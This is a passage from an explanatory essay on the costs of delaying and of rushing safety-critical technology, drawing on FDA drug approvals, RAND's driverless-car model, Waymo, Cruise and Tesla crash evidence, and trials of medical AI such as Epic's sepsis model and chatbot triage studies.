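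At the same hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but said his case did not depend on a list, because the missing drugs included some that companies had never developed. Nelson called the study "totally useless" without a list. Practolol turned out to be a poor example, because British doctors later found that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

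According to Seidman, Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find any congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised an approval had been too frequent to count.

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that wants to protect its reputation for keeping consumers safe. The regulator learns about a drug's danger from trials and treats approval as hard to reverse. It therefore approves a drug only when the expected benefit exceeds both the expected harm and the value of waiting for more information. The value of waiting shrinks as the regulator learns more. Some delay is sensible even for an unbiased regulator. The delay becomes excessive when officials count the harm from approved drugs but not the harm to people still waiting.

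Those people can become visible if they organise. Carpenter also found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had a richer patient organisation or more media coverage. Deadlines can make delay visible too. A 1992 law gave the FDA more money for staff in return for meeting review deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to need severe safety warnings or to leave the market, but they acknowledge that the deadlines may still have done more good than harm. Research summarised in Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021) found that the 1992 reforms benefited patients with little loss of safety.

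A 2021 research brief from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours less regulation, estimates that rushed drug reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. But the brief could not measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs sooner, so its estimate doesn't show whether the rush did more harm than good.

### RAND's model of waiting for better cars

Kalra and Groves (2017) asked in *The Enemy of Good* how many lives would be lost by keeping driverless cars off the market until they were nearly perfect. They compared releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

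Their model does not predict how quickly the cars will improve or how quickly people will adopt them. As *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) explains, users enter their own assumptions about both. They also choose how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, and whether owners can upgrade older driverless cars. The model then calculates deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined:

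| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than human drivers | By 2035 | From the start |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this scenario, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, even though people adopt the better cars faster. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run in any of the 500 scenarios, though in some the totals were similar. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and says that this did not influence the report.

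A one-year example shows how the model works. Suppose 37,000 people a year die on American roads, roughly the toll in 2016, and driverless cars take over 10% of the miles. With human drivers, 3,700 people would have died on those miles. If driverless cars were 10% safer, 3,330 people would die and 370 would be saved. The public would see nine deaths involving driverless cars for every life saved, and nobody could identify the people saved. If the cars were 90% safer, 370 people would die and 3,330 would be saved.

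As a rough estimate, if the toll stays at 37,000 and adoption and safety increase in straight lines between the dates in the table, early release saves about 777,000 lives by 2070 and waiting saves 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumes that people will drive more, but the ratio is almost the same. Only about 53,000 of the 777,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Early release saves more lives mainly because many people already own driverless cars by the time those cars become very safe.

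### Objections to releasing early

Kalra herself warns that a crash could provoke a backlash that stops the industry, and thinks the best time for release is probably somewhere between the two scenarios. Suppose a backlash would wipe out all the benefits until 2070, and waiting would remove any chance of one. On RAND's figures, waiting would then save more lives only if the chance of a backlash after early release were above 47% (1 − 580,000/1,100,000). If a backlash delayed the cars by only 20 years, early release would save roughly as many lives as waiting. Nearly perfect cars would also kill people, so waiting would not entirely remove the risk of a backlash. That risk is a weak reason to wait 20 years, but a good reason to avoid preventable early crashes, especially since people quickly lose trust in machines after seeing them err.

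Another objection is that early release exposes people who never agreed to take part, such as pedestrians, who unlike buyers can't choose whether to encounter a driverless car. But pedestrians didn't agree to be near drunk or distracted drivers either, so if the new cars are safer for them too, delay also puts them at risk without their consent. The objection is much stronger if the cars protect their passengers but endanger pedestrians. A separate limit on the risk to pedestrians would prevent this.

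Kalra and Groves think it implausible that self-driving cars could improve quickly without widespread use. Waymo's record suggests they were too pessimistic about this. After 271 million miles, which is less than Americans drive in an average hour, its cars had had about four-fifths fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Waymo did need to drive on public roads, but only with a small fleet in a few cities.

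This weakens RAND's case without overturning it. Suppose in the rough calculation that the cars become 90% safer by 2035 even without public sales, and then go on sale. If they take 30 years to reach 80% of miles, they save about 533,000 lives by 2070, still far fewer than the 777,000 from early release. If they take only 15 years, they save 733,000, which is close to the early-release total. The number of lives lost by waiting therefore depends heavily on how fast people would switch to a car that was already very safe.

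A more serious problem is that the model assumes the cars' true safety is known. RAND acknowledges in its article that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has become safer than a human driver. By the formula behind Kalra and Paddock's mileage estimates, testers would need to drive the cars about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of confirming that the cars' death rate is 10% below the human rate. A regulator can't apply a rule of releasing cars at "10% safer" if nobody can measure that difference before release.

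If cars that seemed 10% safer were really 30% more dangerous, they would cause 1,110 extra deaths in the example year instead of saving 370 lives. A regulator who thought there was more than a one-in-four chance of this would expect the release to increase deaths that year. Later improvements might make up for those deaths, but they are uncertain too. If the same cars covered only 0.1% of miles, the mistake would cause about 11 extra deaths, and the regulator could still learn a good deal about the cars.

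Waiting can also be worthwhile because it keeps a choice open, as in Carpenter's model. Suppose the hospital board thinks there is a 70% chance that the triage program misses one emergency per thousand, and a 30% chance that it misses four. The board could find out which rate is right by running a three-month test that doesn't use the program on patients, or by putting the program into use.

| The hospital's choice | Expected missed emergencies in the first year | In each later year |
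|---|---|---|
| Never use the program | 150 | 150 |
| Switch it on permanently | 95 | 95 |
| Test for three months, then use it only if it is ready | 97.5 | 80 |
| Switch it on now, and switch it off after three months if it is not ready | 83.75 | 80 |

Testing first is better than a permanent launch because it leads to 2.5 more missed emergencies in the first year but prevents 15 in every later year. But it is worse than a launch that the hospital can reverse, provided that using the system shows whether it is safe as quickly as testing would. Waiting has this kind of value only if it brings new information and a launch would be hard to undo.

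### Releasing in stages

The usual compromise is staged deployment, in which a developer or deployer begins with limited use and expands it only if the results are good enough. According to Seidman, the pharmacologist William Wardell proposed something similar for drugs in the 1970s. He wanted the FDA to rely less on a single decision to approve or reject a drug and more on monitoring it after release.

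The hospital could start by running the program silently, with its labels hidden from the nurses. This exposes patients to no new risk, and it lets the hospital identify some of the victims of delay by listing the patients the program would have marked urgent who turned out to be emergencies. But a silent run can't show how nurses will respond to the labels, so they eventually have to use the program with real patients.

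For the next stage, the hospital could use the program for a randomly chosen half of its adult patients. After ten weeks, each group would include about 5,000 patients. The hospital should expect about 15 missed emergencies in the group sorted by nurses alone, compared with 5 in the program group if the program is ready or 20 if it isn't. If the hospital decides in advance to stop the trial at the twelfth miss with the program, a ready program would fail less than 1% of the time and an unready one would pass about 2% of the time. A fair comparison requires withholding the program from half the patients, which would lead to about ten more missed emergencies if the program is ready.

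The trial works only if the hospital finds out what happened to the patients. If it learns of just one missed emergency in four, because the other patients go home or to another hospital, it will see about 5 misses from the unready program. It expected that many from a ready one, so the unready program will almost always pass. The trial would then have exposed 5,000 patients to a dangerous program and given the hospital a reason to use it on all its other patients.

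This is close to what happened with thalidomide in the United States. The FDA had not approved it, but its American distributor gave more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. Nobody had organised this limited use to reveal the drug's dangers. Seidman reports that doctors did not have to tell patients the drug was experimental, and that much of the evidence companies sent the FDA in those years amounted to testimonials. Ten women who took the American tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

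Each stage of a rollout also has to resemble the next one. Good results from daytime shifts are weak evidence of how a system will perform on a crowded winter night, and a new version of the software may need a new trial. Some dangers appear only at scale. A thousand robotaxis that stop during a power cut can block a city, while ten are only a nuisance. Someone must also be able and willing to stop the expansion. No one can do that with a model that people can download, and a company that has already promised investors a date for entering the next ten cities may go ahead despite a bad result in the first.

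## What do driverless cars show?

Waymo has introduced its robotaxis city by city while publishing their crash record. On surface streets, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In November 2026, California nevertheless barred them from its freeways, calling them an imminent hazard.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven by June 2026. It uses police crash records and mileage data from the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. By a federal estimate, drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them.

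It also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Suppose people drive a tenth of a city's miles downtown, where they have six injury crashes per million miles, and the rest in the suburbs, where they have two. The city average is 2.4. But a robotaxi fleet that drives half its miles downtown should be compared with people who do the same, and they would average four.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, for both its own fleet and human drivers, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Waymo records every crash that involves one of its cars, so dividing the number of human crashes by all human miles would make people look almost twice as safe as they are in comparison. The approximate counts below follow from the differences Waymo publishes.

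| Crashes over the same distance | Human drivers (estimated) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| With any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| With an injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |

Waymo's cars had only three serious crashes, but luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap. If the expected number were nine, the chance of three or fewer would be only about 2%, and nine would still be 84% below the human figure. The result for all injuries also depends little on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%.

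The most important limit is that the comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a useful result. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a driver swerves around a badly stopped robotaxi and hits a lamp post, the crash doesn't count against Waymo. Police data exclude untouched human-driven cars too, so the omission is fair to both, but it leaves some harm unmeasured.

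### An independent check

Waymo's researchers produced these figures, though they published the data so others could repeat the analysis. In July 2026 IIHS, which car insurers fund, released a study that used a different method. Its researchers gathered the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates and any incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or weren't real crashes.

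That left 736 crashes, many of them trivial. Until a rule change in 2025, a company had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, which few human drivers would report to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted any crash in which an airbag went off as reportable, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) classed 22% of the crashes as ones that a person would report, or might. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving without a human driver.

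Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had begun limited service only in 2024. The 4% difference means little, because if human drivers would have had four crashes over the distance Waymo drove in Austin, an equally safe fleet could easily have had anywhere from one to eight. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

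The study depends on the researchers' judgement. But human drivers would have had about 200 reportable crashes over the same 50 million miles (64 divided by 0.32), so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 136 Waymo crashes for Waymo to be no better. The method probably understates Waymo's advantage, because people often don't report crashes that a reasonable person would.

IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as the 82% Waymo found over a longer period. This agreement is good evidence that the advantage did not come from how Waymo built its benchmark. But both studies used Waymo's mileage data, so an error there could affect both results.

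Teoh and colleagues also found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones. This is evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them. The researchers warn, however, that they can't keep reading every crash description as fleets grow.

### How California came to bar Waymo from freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and that five more did so on April 19. The company restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it operated around closures.

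On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25, according to a recall summary, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. Passenger trips gradually resumed from late July, around the time Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) was published.

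The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo's later recall papers list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the robotaxi to slow it down.

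California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. The DMV's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said the company's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". He said this was because cars kept entering construction zones where people were working, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). He told KQED that this had happened after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" in May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo's federal filing describes the May restriction as the company's own decision and mentions no state order.

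Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every market, although the DMV has authority only in California. On November 19 it filed two recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One covers closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer directing traffic before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already updated its cars for the second problem, but Rivers reported on November 30 that it was still working on the first. Its cars still carry passengers on surface streets, and it is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no date for lifting the ban.

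### Why the record and the ban can both be right

Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it can't show that the cars are ready for freeways. Even a comparison that included freeways might hide a serious problem there. Suppose a fleet drives 95 million miles on surface streets at Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and five million miles on freeways at three per million, which is three times the human rate there. The fleet would still have 78% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers would have over the same miles.

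The closed-lane incidents don't show up in crash statistics, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the eleven from the autumn. But a run of harmless incidents, like a clean mileage record, can only limit how high the risk might be, and eleven are compatible with a chance of up to about one in four that the next will end in a collision. The true chance may be far lower, but the people at risk are road workers on foot, next to fast-moving cars.

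The best argument for the ban is that Waymo had already tried to fix the problem with its June software. Its filings list 13 entries into construction zones over 38 days in the spring and 11 closed-lane incidents over 40 days in the autumn. Waymo's fleet was growing, so the rate per mile may have fallen, but Waymo hasn't published the freeway mileage needed to check. The DMV's doubt is still warranted, because there should have been far fewer incidents if the fix had worked well.

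There is a similar doubt about the school-bus fault. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's update had failed, because most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the update. Another recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Although a low injury rate is good evidence about the common dangers of city driving, it is weak evidence that a company has fixed a particular rare one.

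There is also a case against the ban. Roughly 900 people a year die in American work zone crashes, nearly all of them in crashes that involve human drivers. The DMV's statement doesn't compare Waymo with those drivers. Some people who can't take a Waymo on the freeway will take a human-driven car instead. If Waymo's advantage on surface streets carries over to freeways, some of them will be hurt in crashes that a Waymo would have avoided.

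Nobody outside Waymo can weigh these risks properly without data on its freeway miles and crashes. Waymo has that data, so it is reasonable for the DMV to make Waymo supply the proof. The ban is also narrow and easy to reverse, which limits the harm if the DMV is wrong.

### When Cruise lost its regulator's trust

The DMV took much stronger action against Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software then mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

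Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had disrupted the playback at meetings with officials, and that employees who knew about the dragging had not pointed it out.

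On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, saying that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise is the only company to have lost both permits. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

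One crash that began with a human driver's mistake could not show how safe Cruise's cars were overall, and by Cruise's published figures they crashed less often than human drivers. But the DMV depended on Cruise for most of what it knew about the cars. Once it had reason to think Cruise had left out the worst part of this crash, it had less reason to believe the company's accounts of its other crashes.

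This may explain why the DMV barred Cruise from running any driverless cars but barred Waymo, which it has not accused of hiding anything, only from freeways. A regulator that trusts a company's reports can limit an order to the fault they describe. The risk of Cruise's cars remains uncertain. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, but it had no mileage data to calculate a crash rate. New state rules require companies to report more data and meet stricter readiness criteria, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

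### What Tesla's records can show

Most of Tesla's published safety figures concern cars with a person at the wheel. Its long-running safety report counts a crash if an airbag or similar restraint went off and the driver-assistance system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. A human was supposed to be supervising, so the result reflects the driver and the software together. IIHS warns that people find supervising such systems monotonous, which can weaken their attention, and that many drivers trust the systems too much. A car that drives itself with nobody watching has different risks.

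Drivers also choose where to use the software. Suppose highways have a third as many crashes per mile as the average road, and people switch the software on only there. Tesla could then report a crash rate two-thirds below average even if the software prevented no crashes.

Federal crash reports are a better source for Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla reported 14 crashes in Austin up to mid-January 2026, or 17.5 per million miles, with a safety monitor in the car for nearly all of the distance. That is more than four times the rate that the IIHS results imply for human drivers, which is about four police-reportable crashes per million miles. But Tesla's total includes minor crashes, so the comparison isn't fair until somebody removes them, as IIHS did for Waymo.

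| How many of Tesla's 14 crashes a person would have reported | Rate per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | About 70% lower |
| 3 (close to the 22% in the IIHS study) | 3.75 | About the same |
| 14 | 17.5 | More than four times as high |

The share is probably above 22%, because the 2025 rule change let companies stop reporting the most minor crashes. An outsider would have to read what happened in each crash to find the right row. Tesla had NHTSA withhold those descriptions from its early robotaxi reports as confidential business information. Waymo competes in the same market and lets the public read its descriptions, even though they might reveal something useful to a competitor.

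Even a complete set of descriptions would be hard to interpret, because the monitors may have prevented crashes that the software would have caused alone. Tesla's 380,000 miles without a monitor avoid that problem but are too few to support strong conclusions. The public evidence shows neither that Tesla's robotaxis are ready nor that they are more dangerous than human drivers. Tesla could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the descriptions, along with its miles in each city with and without a monitor.

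### What the public came to believe

AAA, the American motoring association, has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

| AAA survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024 | 66% |
| Early 2025 | 61% |

AAA let people answer "unsure" in the later surveys, so the first two rows are not directly comparable with the rest. The AAA Foundation, the association's research arm, has a more consistent series. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that people became less comfortable with the idea of fully automated robotaxis over those years. Waymo's public driverless service began in 2020 and built up a good crash record over the same period. If the public had been following that record, comfort should have risen.

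Events explain some of the changes. Fear rose ten points between late 2017 and April 2018, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, shortly before the second survey. But the 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023 came before the Cruise crash, and fear was slightly lower in the first survey after that crash than it had been the year before. AAA connected the 2023 rise with well-known crashes in which drivers had relied too much on driver assistance. If that is right, people became more afraid of driverless cars because of crashes involving a different kind of system. Lee and See would call this poor specificity, since the fear attached to automation in general.

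Personal experience may matter too. The AAA Foundation found that drivers increasingly trusted driver assistance and thought it safer. Many could try it in their own cars, while few had access to a robotaxi. But people also became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways, which most Americans have never ridden, so experience can't fully explain the change.

Riders learn little about safety from their own trips. Over 500 five-mile trips, the chance of being in an injury crash is about 0.2% at Waymo's rate and 0.9% at the human rate, so almost all regular riders will avoid one either way.

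Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that companies would earn more trust by being open about what their cars can't do, including how often they need help from remote staff. He also thinks that people expect robots to be better than humans, and that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. If that means at least ten times safer, Waymo's cars meet the standard for serious-injury crashes, which they have about a nineteenth as often as human drivers, but not for injury crashes as a whole, which they have a little under a fifth as often. A person who knows these figures and still won't ride may have a stricter acceptance threshold. Someone who wrongly believes that Waymo's cars crash more often than people do could give the same answer to AAA's question about fear.

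## What does medical AI show?

Most medical AI advises someone instead of acting alone, so its effect on patients depends on the hospital and the user as well as the software. Developers usually test only the software. An alarm that does well in those tests may miss most cases at another hospital, and a chatbot that gives the right diagnosis in tests may fail to convey it to the person asking. Even after a large trial goes well, health services can have good reasons to hesitate before adopting a system.

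### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, affects one in three patients who die in American hospitals, and early treatment can save lives. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which also offers a model that monitors patients for sepsis. The model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes, and a high score triggers an alert. Epic built version 1 from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

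*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a model that hundreds of hospitals were already using. Across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

An alarm is most useful for patients whom doctors are slow to treat. Epic's sepsis prediction model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Of the patients with sepsis it missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway and about 680 did not, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model therefore caught about one in five of the patients who most needed it.

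*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh's explanation of why the Michigan team's figures differed from Epic's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Version 1 of the model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used a different definition of sepsis. A hospital could therefore have false confidence in the model because of an accurate figure that didn't measure what its doctors needed.

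The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

Epic disputed the Michigan study, saying the researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false alarms. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked the model with a 4% fall in deaths from sepsis. The low threshold explains some of the false alarms, but a higher one would have missed even more patients.

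### What changed in version 2

In 2022 Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned version 2. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 without tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston.

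| Test | AUC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Patients flagged for each true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 33% | 8 |
| Version 1, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7 to 14 |
| Version 2, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 4 to 8 |
| Version 2, Boston, untuned | 0.86 | 62% | 7 |

Version 2 is clearly better, and this time the independent results are about as good as Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. But each hospital still has to check the model for itself. At each site, Wong and colleagues chose the alert threshold that would catch 60% of cases, and the thresholds ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer cases.

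The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught there to about 42%.

Even a good AUC can give a poor idea of what it is like to work with the alerts. The figures in the table treat each hospital stay as one case. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which ignores any earlier false alarms. But a nurse has to judge each alert when it arrives. When the researchers assessed the scores hour by hour, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24. Hospitals often mute alerts temporarily to spare their staff. In this test, muting them for eight hours lowered the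 AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can silence a later true one.

The tuned model did better in Wong and colleagues' own test of individual scores, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.86 over the following four hours. The two methods differ, so it is unclear how much of that advantage came from tuning. Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives.

As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. The Michigan result is therefore still relevant to a product doctors rely on, four years after its publication.

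### When a chatbot knows the answer but its user doesn't

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in these situations. Participants chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

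When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Information was lost both before and after the models suggested conditions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their score when they had the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and only seven of those users supplied more later. More was lost after the models made their suggestions, when about half of the people who had been given a relevant condition left it out of their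 final answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions, only about a third of which were right, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

The models made mistakes of their own. Two people described a brain haemorrhage to a model in very similar words, and one got advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Even with the full scenario, the models gave wrong advice on what to do more than 40% of the time, so better communication alone would not have fixed the problem.

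Standard tests did little to predict these problems. In some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the relevant conditions, but fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right. When the researchers replaced the human participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and the scenarios that were easy for them differed from those that were easy for real people. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that benchmarks skip a crucial stage of a consultation because they start after someone has put the patient's problem into words.

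Real patients might try harder than paid volunteers, or be too frightened to think clearly. The three models also date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. A better chatbot could recover some of the lost information by asking more questions. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom checker, some designed to ask follow-up questions. But it assessed the conditions the chatbot listed, so it can't show whether users then make better decisions.

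*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a 6,360-person trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, is closer to Bean and colleagues' experiment because it compares people using a chatbot with people using a search engine. It finished in July 2025, so its model is no longer new either. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences that was recruiting in 2026, tests whether a more structured chatbot can fix both users' incomplete descriptions and their misreading of its advice. Bean and colleagues' numbers may be out of date, but trials like these have not yet reported on current models, and higher exam scores alone don't show that the problem is solved.

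### Better notes but similar outcomes in Kenya

Doctors can rely too much on a model's answers, even though they should find it easier than the public to judge medical advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 decisions about skin conditions with help from a model, without being warned that it was sometimes wrong. The model made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on its wrong answers, a form of automation bias.

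The best evidence from real clinics comes from a trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In 2025 they randomly assigned 103 Kenyan clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check their notes during each visit and warn them of possible errors. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025) reports that an earlier study of about 40,000 visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

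The trial measured patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics, and one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

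Clinicians with the tool did write better notes, and experts were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. One reason this didn't lead to a clear benefit may be that clinicians often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 918 safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 195 fully and ignored 232. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these involved good advice, because only 82 warnings were not rated safe and appropriate.

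A clinician's own experience can be much more persuasive than such a result. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a seriously ill child home if the tool hadn't checked her work. Her story is a good reason to think the tool can help, but without a trial, nobody could tell how often it helps or how often it leads someone to make a mistake.

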